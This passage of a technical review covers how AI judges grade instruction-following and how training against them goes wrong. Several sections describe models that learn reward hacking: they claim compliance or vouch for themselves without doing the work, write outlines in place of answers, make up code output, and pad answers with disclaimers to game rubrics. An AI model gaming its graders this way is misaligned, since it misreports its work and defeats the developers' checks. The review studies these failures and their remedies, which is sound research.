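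### Requirements that judges disagree about

An average over mostly easy requirements is a poor measure of how well judges handle difficult ones. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, built a test from requirements on which judges disagreed. They took human-written or human-checked rubrics from existing benchmarks and had four judges mark answers against the full list. They discarded every item on which all four agreed and asked the judges about the remaining items one at a time. If the four now agreed, the item went into an easy set of 2,034. If not, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. If those two agreed, the item went into a hard set of 1,452.

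The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on broken requirements. A judge that always answered "met" would score 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as their judge, scored 84.41% on the easy set and 55.97% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.04% and o3 84.81%.

The way the hard set was built affects some of these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the set, so its mistakes are overrepresented there. The score for o3 is inflated because o3 helped supply the labels. GPT-4o had neither role, so its result is more informative. Two people who checked 160 items from both sets agreed with 85% of the labels, so even a perfect judge might score only about 85%. GPT-4o's 56% is still far below that, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is in general, because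 the hard items are a small selection from a pool of 20,685 requirements.

Whether form or style is harder to judge depends on the model. Across both sets, GPT-4o was right on 67.0% of requirements about form, such as quantities, layout and order, and on 74.7% of those about style. o3-mini was right on 87.3% of the form requirements and 78.5% of the style requirements. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason at length, which may help it check counts and order. Format structure was among the types most judges had trouble with, and Pan and colleagues suggest rule-based checks for it.

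A lenient judge can also make a model look better than it is. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers by a small Qwen model against full checklists, without reasoning first. GPT-4o gave the answers 80% and GPT-5.1 gave them 55%. When the judges considered one requirement per call and explained their reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a model could mistake the difference between the judges for progress.

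### One requirement per call

In IF-RewardBench, the judge gives a separate verdict on each constraint, but all in a single response. Pan and colleagues tested whether separate calls work better. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 with reasoning scored 82.17% when given one requirement per call and 70.44% when given the whole checklist.

The way the items were chosen exaggerates this advantage. GPT-4.1 was one of the four original judges, and an item entered the easy set only if those judges disagreed when given the full checklist but agreed when asked about each requirement separately. GPT-4.1 was therefore almost bound to do well on the easy items with separate calls, and it scored 95.72%. On the hard items, separate calls improved its score by only about four points. Qwen2.5-32B, which was not used to choose the items, gained about five points on the hard set and eleven on the easy one.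 Separate calls probably help, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

The accuracy lost by combining questions also depends on the length of the material. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and on records of coding agents at work averaging 49,400. (The lead author is not the Peng who led the work on constraint pairs.) On the reports, putting four requirements in one call changed balanced accuracy by less than two points for each of the six judges tested. On the coding records, putting five requirements in one call lowered GLM-5.1's score by 35 points and Kimi K2.6's by 20. These tests used a fifth of the data, including only about 170 coding items, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

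### Reports and coding sessions

When given one requirement per call, the best judges in that study did about as well as people. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 requirements with human labels. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, where the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. Weaker judges fell much further behind on coding, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 70.8%.

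These scores are far higher than those on IF-RewardBench partly because they are measured differently. Only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were broken. A judge that was right on 89.4% of the met requirements and 89.4% of the broken ones would catch about 130 violations but also raise about 74 false alarms. Its F1 for broken requirements would be 0.74, matching the human score on IF-RewardBench. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, which makes the rest easier to judge.

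They describe two common errors. A judge may accept partial evidence as full compliance, or it may add a condition that the requirement doesn't contain and fail an answer that should pass.

One requirement was that all the information in a report fall within 2019–2023. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview marked it as met because the report gave that period as its time frame, but missed older evidence in the text. A program that listed every year mentioned in the report would at least have flagged the passages that needed checking.

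In the other example, a coding agent had to write to the user in Chinese. It wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because English matched the user's prompt. A language detector would have caught the error. The judge evidently identified the language correctly, but it applied a general rule about matching the user's language instead of the stated requirement. Asking a judge about a single requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that it will apply that requirement as written.

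Stricter instructions don't reliably solve these problems. When Peng and colleagues told judges to pass only explicit and complete compliance, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding, but Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Repeated votes also have a limit, since they reinforce any mistake a judge makes more than half the time. With nine votes, GPT-OSS-120B's coding score fell by 3.6 points. Combining different judges looks more promising. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly overall on the reports, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% there and 20.6% on coding.

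## Training a model against a judge that misses violations

If a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, an answer with a violation the judge misses gets the same reward as one that meets the requirement. In their 2026 work on reward precision, Zeng and colleagues compared models trained on an AI judge's verdicts with models trained on rewards computed by code. They concluded that the accuracy of a reward matters more than the variety of constraints it covers.

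### Three training sets

Zeng and colleagues took their data from *VerIF* by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), which has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Code checks the hard constraints, about 22% of the total, and Qwen3-32B judges the soft ones. Zeng and colleagues trained models on the hard constraints alone, the soft ones alone, and a mixture of both. They describe the hard-only set as 22.3% of the data, but that is the percentage of constraints, so it doesn't show how many instructions the set contains.

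They trained four models with GRPO for 600 steps, with eight answers per instruction and an all-or-nothing reward. They then tested the models on five benchmarks. IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF (three-turn conversations in eight languages) contain only hard constraints. FollowBench and CFBench also contain soft constraints. FollowBench scores answers with both code and an AI judge, and CFBench uses only an AI judge.

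### How many violations each grader catches

Zeng and colleagues compared AI judges with the expert labels they had used to check their verifiers. The labels cover answers to 100 instructions from IFEval and 100 from CFBench. The table gives the percentage of violations the judges caught (recall). The judges saw the constraints either all at once or one at a time.

| Grader | Hard, all at once | Hard, one at a time | Soft, all at once | Soft, one at a time |
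|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 81.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 69.2 | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.1 | 61.7 | 33.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6 | 59.3 | 20.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.2 | 29.6 | 12.3 | 39.3 |

These figures are rough. The model that wrote the answers normally meets all the constraints in about 72% of IFEval's prompts, so with one answer per prompt there would be about 28 violations. The margin of error on Qwen3-32B's 30.6% would then be about 17 points either way. Even with that margin, Qwen3-32B scores far below code, but the gap between code and Gemini could be chance.

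### What the missed violations do to the reward

A judge with a recall of 30.6% gives the full reward of 1 to about seven in ten answers that violate a constraint. Violating answers therefore average 0.69, and complying adds only 0.31, even if the judge never rejects a compliant answer. Complying would add 1 with a perfect grader. It adds about 0.81 with code and 0.59 with Qwen3-32B judging one constraint at a time.

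GRPO compares the answers within a group, so the damage from a missed violation also depends on the other answers. Suppose four of eight answers comply. With a perfect verifier, each compliant answer gets an advantage of +1 and each violating answer gets −1. If a judge catches only one of the four violations, seven answers score 1 and get an advantage of +0.38, including three that broke a constraint, while the one it caught gets −2.65. The violating answers average −0.38, so training still favours compliance, but the average difference between compliant and violating answers shrinks from 2 to 0.76. If the judge catches each violation independently with a probability of 30.6%, it will pass all eight answers in 23% of such groups, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

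In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a general formula for the average difference in advantage between good and bad answers. It is J/σ, where J is the share of good answers that get the reward minus the share of bad answers that get it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Their theory predicts that as long as J is above zero and the judge's errors are random, training still shifts the model towards good answers, only more slowly.

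The slowdown can be large. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and rewarded a random 70% of the wrong ones, almost exactly Qwen3-32B's miss rate on hard constraints. After 1,410 steps, the model solved 14.6% of test problems, up from about 12.8% before training. With accurate rewards, it solved 20.8% after the same number of steps. The model trained on noisy rewards therefore improved less than a quarter as much, and the run was too short to show whether it would eventually catch up.

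In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, Qwen3-32B judged the soft constraints but not the hard ones. Its recall on soft constraints was 20.9% when it judged all constraints at once and 54.7% when it judged them one at a time. They treat judging all at once as the default, but their reward formula uses a separate verdict for each constraint, so it isn't clear which figure applies to the training runs.

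### Higher rewards and lower test scores

During training, the soft-only model earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only model but scored about 2% lower on the tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit a grader's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

The higher reward doesn't establish hacking, because the two models had different graders. Suppose each model met all its constraints in 60% of its answers. A perfect checker would give an average reward of 0.60, while a judge that caught only 20.9% of violations would give 0.92. A lenient judge can produce a much larger difference than 4% without any change in the model's behaviour. Better evidence of hacking would be that the judge's reward kept rising while independently checked compliance stalled or fell.

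The soft-only models also got better at following instructions, but by less. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every constraint, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

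Hard-only training beat soft-only training for all four models, and in 17 of the 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks. Compared with training on a mixture of both, its average was higher for two models and lower for the other two, never by more than 0.6 points. These averages don't support Zeng and colleagues' claim that hard-only training consistently beat the mixture. Adding the soft constraints and a slow, expensive judge brought no clear benefit on these tests.

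Even the advantage of hard-only over soft-only training depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Three of the five test only hard constraints, the kind the hard-only models were trained on. The hard-only models led by an average of 2.9 points on those three, but by only 0.8 on FollowBench and CFBench. On CFBench, training on the mixture tied with hard-only training for two models and beat it for the other two.

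Hard-only training carried over to soft constraints to some extent, raising every model's CFBench score by 2 to 5 points. Zeng and colleagues think the models learned a general skill of following instructions. As evidence, they report that the hard-only model's attention (the weights it assigns to earlier words as it writes) shifted away from the constraints in a prompt and toward the underlying question, while the soft-only model's shifted the other way. They acknowledge that they have no direct measure of such a skill, and the shift in attention could equally be a side effect of training on different prompts.

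Two other findings make it risky to conclude that code checks are enough. In *VerIF*'s own experiments on the same data, with a different starting model and judge, code-only training did worst. *LIFT* (2026) also found that a code-only reward can teach a model to write short, degenerate answers that meet every constraint. A benchmark that checks only constraints won't detect this problem.

### Making the code checks unreliable

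Soft-only training differs from hard-only training in both its grader and its constraints, so either could explain the lower scores. Zeng and colleagues tried to separate the two by making the code checks less reliable. During hard-only training, they set the reward to 1 with probability p, regardless of what the answer had earned. This rewarded some violations without penalising compliance, much as a lenient judge does.

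Test scores generally fell as p rose, but noise of up to 10% did no harm, and the IFEval score rose slightly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that rare errors mostly don't change how answers within a group are ranked, and that a little noise may encourage the model to try new kinds of answers.

This tolerance is weak evidence about training against a judge like Qwen3-32B. If code catches 81.2% of violations, setting a tenth of the rewards to 1 still leaves it catching about 73%, more than any judge in the table caught on hard constraints. p would have to be about 62% to lower that rate to Qwen3-32B's 30.6%.

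Zeng and colleagues also converted the judge's lower recall into an equivalent noise level. At the same level, such as p = 50%, the hard-only, soft-only and mixture models differed by less than 0.5% on IFEval. This fits their view that the reward's accuracy explains most of the difference. But the soft-only model may have scored lower on IFEval because its training didn't include the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, in which case the match with a noisy hard-only model could be a coincidence. Their account of CFBench is also hard to follow, because they report that the hard-only model did significantly better than the other two and then conclude that noise stopped it from generalising.

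A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same hard constraints, grading one with code and the other with Qwen3-32B. Any difference between them would come from the grader. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B's recall on hard constraints but didn't train a model against its verdicts.

Their evidence that variety matters little is even weaker. They gave each instruction more constraints and found no consistent improvement. But an instruction can have many constraints of the same type, and each extra one also makes an all-or-nothing reward harder to earn.

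### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random noise may also be a poor imitation of a judge's errors, because a model can't learn to cause random errors. A judge that passes a 53-word answer to a request for 50 words will probably pass many such answers, and a model can learn to write them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that rewarded all correct answers and certain wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved after training.

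| Wrong answers that earned the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10% of the correct result | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did much less harm than errors with a pattern. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to get close enough. After about 50 steps almost every answer earned the reward, so the models had little left to learn from. In the "Certainly" runs, the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and began their answers with that word. In the "python" runs, they wrote code and made up its output, so they lost the ability to do the sums.

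The near-miss result is the closest parallel to a judge that overlooks slightly overlong answers. It suggests that a model trained against such a judge might learn to land near a word limit and then stop improving. But when Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, this only slowed training in most runs, because the models had trouble hitting that range reliably. The "python" error also did little harm when it applied only half the time.

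A judge is most dangerous when its mistakes are consistent and easy to trigger, and recall measures neither property. There is some reason to worry about Qwen3-32B, which seemed to repeat most of its mistakes from run to run in Wen and colleagues' tests. Treating those mistakes as random noise may therefore understate the harm it can do, although nobody has shown that a model trained against it can find and exploit its mistakes on word limits or formats.

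Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and likewise concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. But the evidence covers few kinds of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that a grader's accuracy can change as the model improves. One judge caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Zeng and colleagues measured their judges on answers written before training, so recall may have been lower by the end of training.

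### Filtering the training data

Zeng and colleagues propose two changes to the training data. They train the model briefly on the full set (for example, for five passes) and delete every instruction whose answers never earned a reward. They also limit each remaining instruction to at most one soft constraint.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture raised its average score from 51.6 to 57.3. With the filter it reached 62.7, and with both changes 64.8. The two changes therefore added 7.5 points to the mixture's result, mostly from the filter. For Qwen2.5-32B, they added 5.5 points. Zeng and colleagues report a headline gain of 13.4%, but that compares the 7B model with its score before any of this training.

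These gains are much larger than any difference between hard-only training and the mixture, but they aren't clearly due to more accurate rewards. The filter deletes an instruction only if none of its answers earned a reward, so it can't remove a violation that the judge wrongly rewarded. Nor were the deleted instructions misleading the model, since it learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. A simpler explanation is that deleting these instructions leaves more of the training steps for ones the model can learn from.

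Limiting instructions to one soft constraint is more likely to make the rewards more accurate, since Qwen3-32B catches far more violations when it checks one constraint at a time. The limit added 2.1 points, but some of that gain could come from easier instructions, which also make rewards more frequent.

Neither change seems to have reduced the 7B model's general ability much. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 92.1 to 92.3, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.5 to 73.1. For the 32B model, each training step took 8.2 minutes, compared with 19.6 for the mixture, mainly because the judge had less text to process. That 58% reduction doesn't include the time for the preliminary training run.

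## Rubric training that rewards claims of compliance

An AI judge may give an answer credit for merely claiming to comply, for example by stating that it covers every point. A model in training can then learn to make the claim without doing the work. Several recent studies of rubric training found models doing this. One also found that answers can meet more of a rubric while getting worse overall. The rubrics in these studies mostly list facts and explanations that a good answer should contain, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to requirements such as word limits and forbidden letters.

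### Re-marking by three stronger judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had a weighted rubric that the model never saw. A single AI judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the share of the rubric's weight that the answer earned. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the current model's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training.

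To see what the model was learning at each stage of training, the researchers looked at new credits, which are criteria that the training judge marked as met at that stage but not 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The table gives percentages.

| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
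|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the panel before training | 82.9 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| New credits that were wrong | 39, rising to 65 | 15–21 | 63, rising to 75 | 19–28 |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together, and the share of wrong credits showed no upward trend. The 14B and 32B Qwen models showed the same pattern as the 7B model when trained on the medical questions with the weak judge.

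The trend in wrong credits is more informative than the level, because verdicts that change within 25 steps are often borderline and judges make more mistakes on borderline cases. Even a model that had learned nothing would therefore receive some wrong credits. The rise might also partly reflect there being fewer genuine improvements left to make. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the weak judge did harm the model's performance. The model scored 0.214 before training. With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, while with the strong judge it ended at 0.316.

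The two training judges perform fairly similarly on fixed answers. Against experts' labels, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 of 76.3 on medical answers and 74.5 on science answers, while GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on both, roughly the same as the panel's members. This gap of four to six points grew much larger when a model had hundreds of training steps to find the weaker judge's mistakes. The panel's verdicts are only a second opinion, since its members also make mistakes.

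Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases in which judges wrongly gave an answer credit by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Only about 3% of the total involved accepting fewer items than the criterion required, the mistake closest to a missed hard constraint. That share may be low because few criteria specified a number of items.

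### Meeting more of the rubric with a worse answer

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers from before and after the medical training run that used the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the answers from after the run on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the answers from before the run on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

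| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science, compared with about 1.0 and 0.3 for the strong judge.

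The size of this effect depends on the judging prompt. The prompt for judging without a rubric lists conciseness among its five qualities and includes an instruction to mark down long lists that contain several errors, so it disadvantages the kind of answer that the training produced. In the same comparison on HealthBench's questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and the panel's majority preferred the untrained model in 57% of the pairs without a tie.

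The rubrics may explain much of the change. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers went from meeting 27.6% of them to meeting 42.5%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that require an answer to leave something out, such as invented eligibility rules, carried 5.0% of the weight, and the share met fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

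A ban on commas would be a criterion of this second kind. In a 100-point rubric with these proportions, an answer could break every ban, lose five points, and more than make up for it with the eight points available for disclaimers. The penalty would be too small even if the judge caught every violation, because the rubric gives the bans so little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They didn't train a model on reweighted rubrics, and they ran each configuration only once.

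### Answers that vouch for themselves

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a cruder failure in a common two-stage training method. In the first stage, a large teacher model is shown the rubric and told to write answers that maximise the score, and a small student model learns to imitate those answers without seeing the rubric. In the second stage, the student is trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-32B marks its answers against the rubric.

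On science questions, the student's answers increasingly claimed to be complete, correct or long enough. In one example, asked to derive a physics formula, the student described a derivation as if it had given one and claimed a length of several thousand words. The judge gave it full marks, while another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648. A word count could have tested the claimed length, which is a hard constraint.

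The researchers examined 4,096 answers from step 600. A search for keywords and phrases flagged 3,082 (75.2%). The same judge marked the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The researchers then removed the credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

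| Marking | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Second marking | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The 1,014 unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost an average of 0.57 each. Qwen3-32B could evidently recognise missing content once instructed to look for it. During training, it had given verdicts on all the criteria at once, without explanations. The second marking changed both the instructions and the amount of work the judge had to do, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

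The original marking also gave full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from the rubric score in those groups.

Changing the teacher's instructions did not solve the problem. In another run, Wang, Shi and colleagues asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score. The student then learned to write outlines of what an answer should discuss instead of the answer. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers as possible outlines, and a second marking lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

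### Distillation as a remedy

To fix this, Wang, Shi and colleagues propose replacing the first stage with *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own answer, and at each token the teacher, which can see the rubric, supplies probabilities for the next token. The student learns to match those probabilities instead of copying the teacher's complete answers. Reinforcement learning with the same judge follows as before.

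After 600 steps, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this student's answers, and the second marking lowered its mean score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The small drop is weaker evidence than the low share of flagged answers, because the researchers re-marked only those answers. A keyword search can still miss claims in unfamiliar wording.

A separate test on new science questions found a much smaller advantage for distillation. GPT-4o-mini marked every answer and had to support its verdicts with quotations where it could. The 7B student scored 0.829 with distillation and 0.815 with imitation, and the 3B student scored 0.735 and 0.682. Either the imitation-trained models made fewer empty claims here, or GPT-4o-mini missed many of them. The second explanation is plausible, given how GPT-4o-mini performed as the weak judge for Mahmoud and colleagues.

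Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the imitating student learned to claim compliance from the teacher, and that reinforcement learning then amplified the habit. If so, distillation makes the student start out with fewer such claims but doesn't fix the judge's weakness, which the student could still learn to exploit in a longer training run.

### Adding criteria against self-assessment

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Their method, RIFL, generates a rubric for each training prompt and has an AI judge check every criterion. In early experiments, the model added assurances that it had followed all the instructions. In response, the researchers added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete and not cut off.

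RIFL gives a reward of 1 only if an answer meets every criterion. This makes the two additions more powerful, since an answer can lose its whole reward for a single self-assessment. If the reward were the share of criteria met, a self-assessment would lower it by only a tenth on a ten-item rubric, and the answer could still gain overall by misleading the judge into marking two unmet criteria as met.

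The researchers also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723). The table shows the language model's results in percent. AdvancedIF is the researchers' own benchmark, with 1,645 prompts and rubrics written by experts, and MultiChallenge tests longer conversations.

| Benchmark | Who checks the answers | Before RIFL | After RIFL |
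|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | o3-mini | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | o3-mini | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | Code | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The gain of 6.7 points on AdvancedIF is substantial, but it depends on an AI judge about as accurate as the one used in training. The score barely changed on IFEval, the only benchmark checked by code. IFEval leaves little room for improvement at 90%, so this doesn't show that the gain on AdvancedIF is illusory. A harder test with code checks, such as IFBench, would have been more informative.

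He and colleagues say that the two criteria fully addressed the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison of answers with and without them. They don't report how often self-assessments occurred or how much of the 6.7 points came from the criteria. When they compared ways of computing the reward, the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF, against 53.6 for the share of criteria met. For a reward halfway between the two, they report an average of 55.7, but the three category scores they list average 52.8.

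### Does rewarding self-praise lead to broken constraints?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) link self-praise to hard constraints more directly with a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on the instructions from *VerIF*, with an AI judge's score as the reward. In one run, they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected explicit self-praise. They then tested the models on IFBench, which is scored by code, and Arena-Hard, which is scored by an AI judge.

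| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge's score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Judge's score plus bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model trained with the bonus scored almost ten points lower on IFBench's requirements than the one trained without it. With 300 prompts, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The problem did not show up in the Arena-Hard scores, so a developer who relied on an AI judge could have missed it.

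The bonus made the judge's weakness far more blatant than normal, so the experiment shows what such a weakness can do but not how common it is. Self-praise may also break some constraints directly, by adding words to an answer that has a length limit or a required ending. Bonuses for particular words or a particular format lowered the IFBench score to 27.3, which suggests that part of the harm comes from rewarding anything unrelated to the task.

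### Reasoning judges

The results of Mahmoud and colleagues support using a better judge, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model can learn to mislead strong judges too. They had GPT-OSS-120B score a large set of answers, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The researchers then trained three language models against the small judges and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

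The judges that didn't reason failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The language models trained with them eventually earned nearly full marks from these judges, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the models fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7 on a standard scale, but the training still failed.

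The researchers read more than 100 answers from the best-scoring model, a trained Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to avoid the task and vouch for its own response in every one. The reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem because GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising along with theirs, but GPT-OSS-120B failed to detect this pattern even after several changes to its instructions. On Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

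This weakens the case for relying on a stronger judge, because GPT-OSS-120B worked well for Mahmoud and colleagues as the strong training judge. Their 7B runs ended before step 500, while the sharp rise in scores that Liu, Yu and colleagues observed began only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, but a longer run with the strong judge might have gone wrong too. The result also shows the danger of using only AI judges to check one another. The misleading answers worked on three judges from two developers, so judges from different families can share a weakness.

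### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the rubric during training and leaves the judge unchanged. At each training step, it computes the reward without a random part of each question's rubric, always keeping at least three criteria. It scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion therefore earns credit only some of the time.

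They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark answers to separate test questions. The table gives Claude's percent scores for the 8B model, first at their peak and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
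| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late scores by 2.0 points on the medical questions and 7.0 on the science ones. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on the medical questions and from 37.3% to 29.5% on the science ones. The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick, added another 0.8 points on the medical questions and 1.5 on the science ones. Almost all of these figures come from single training runs.

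Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Finding the peak normally takes a stronger judge, and Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

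Dropout could be a poor fit for hard constraints. Yang and colleagues show that it adds the most noise when an answer's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. This happens when an answer stands out from its group only by keeping to a word limit, so the model might learn to respect the limit more slowly. The researchers mention exempting some criteria from dropout but haven't tested it. Constraints that code can check would be obvious candidates for exemption, since a reliable verifier is much harder to game.

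### Demanding quoted evidence

A judge that must quote the passage supporting each verdict has nothing to quote when an answer only claims to contain a derivation. Requiring quotes should also expose many of the cases in which Mahmoud and colleagues found judges giving credit for something the answer only implied. When Wang, Shi and colleagues re-marked answers using a judge that had to quote its evidence and was warned about empty claims, the score fell by about half.

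So far, though, the evidence covers only detecting a known trick after training. The researchers didn't use the stricter marking as a training reward, so nobody knows whether a model would find a way around it, for example by writing passages that look like evidence. Revised instructions failed in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, which is a reason for caution.

Quotation also can't help with many hard constraints, such as a 50-word limit or a ban on commas, because no single passage can show that the whole text meets them. The quotation rules for GPT-4o-mini let the judge give a verdict on such constraints without a quotation, and a verifier can supply the missing evidence.

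## Adding code checks to a preference reward

Reward models often fail to penalise responses that break a word limit, and a word counter doesn't measure the quality of the prose. Several groups have therefore built a *hybrid reward*, which combines a verifier's results with the score of a reward model or AI judge. How they combine the two determines whether a polished response that breaks a requirement can still get the higher reward. Peng and colleagues add the two together in RewardAgent, which they tested on their own constraint pairs.

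### How RewardAgent scores an answer

Given the request for a summary of at most 50 words, without commas, RewardAgent first passes it to a language model that acts as a router. The router reads short descriptions of two checks, one for constraints and one for facts, and picks the ones the request needs.

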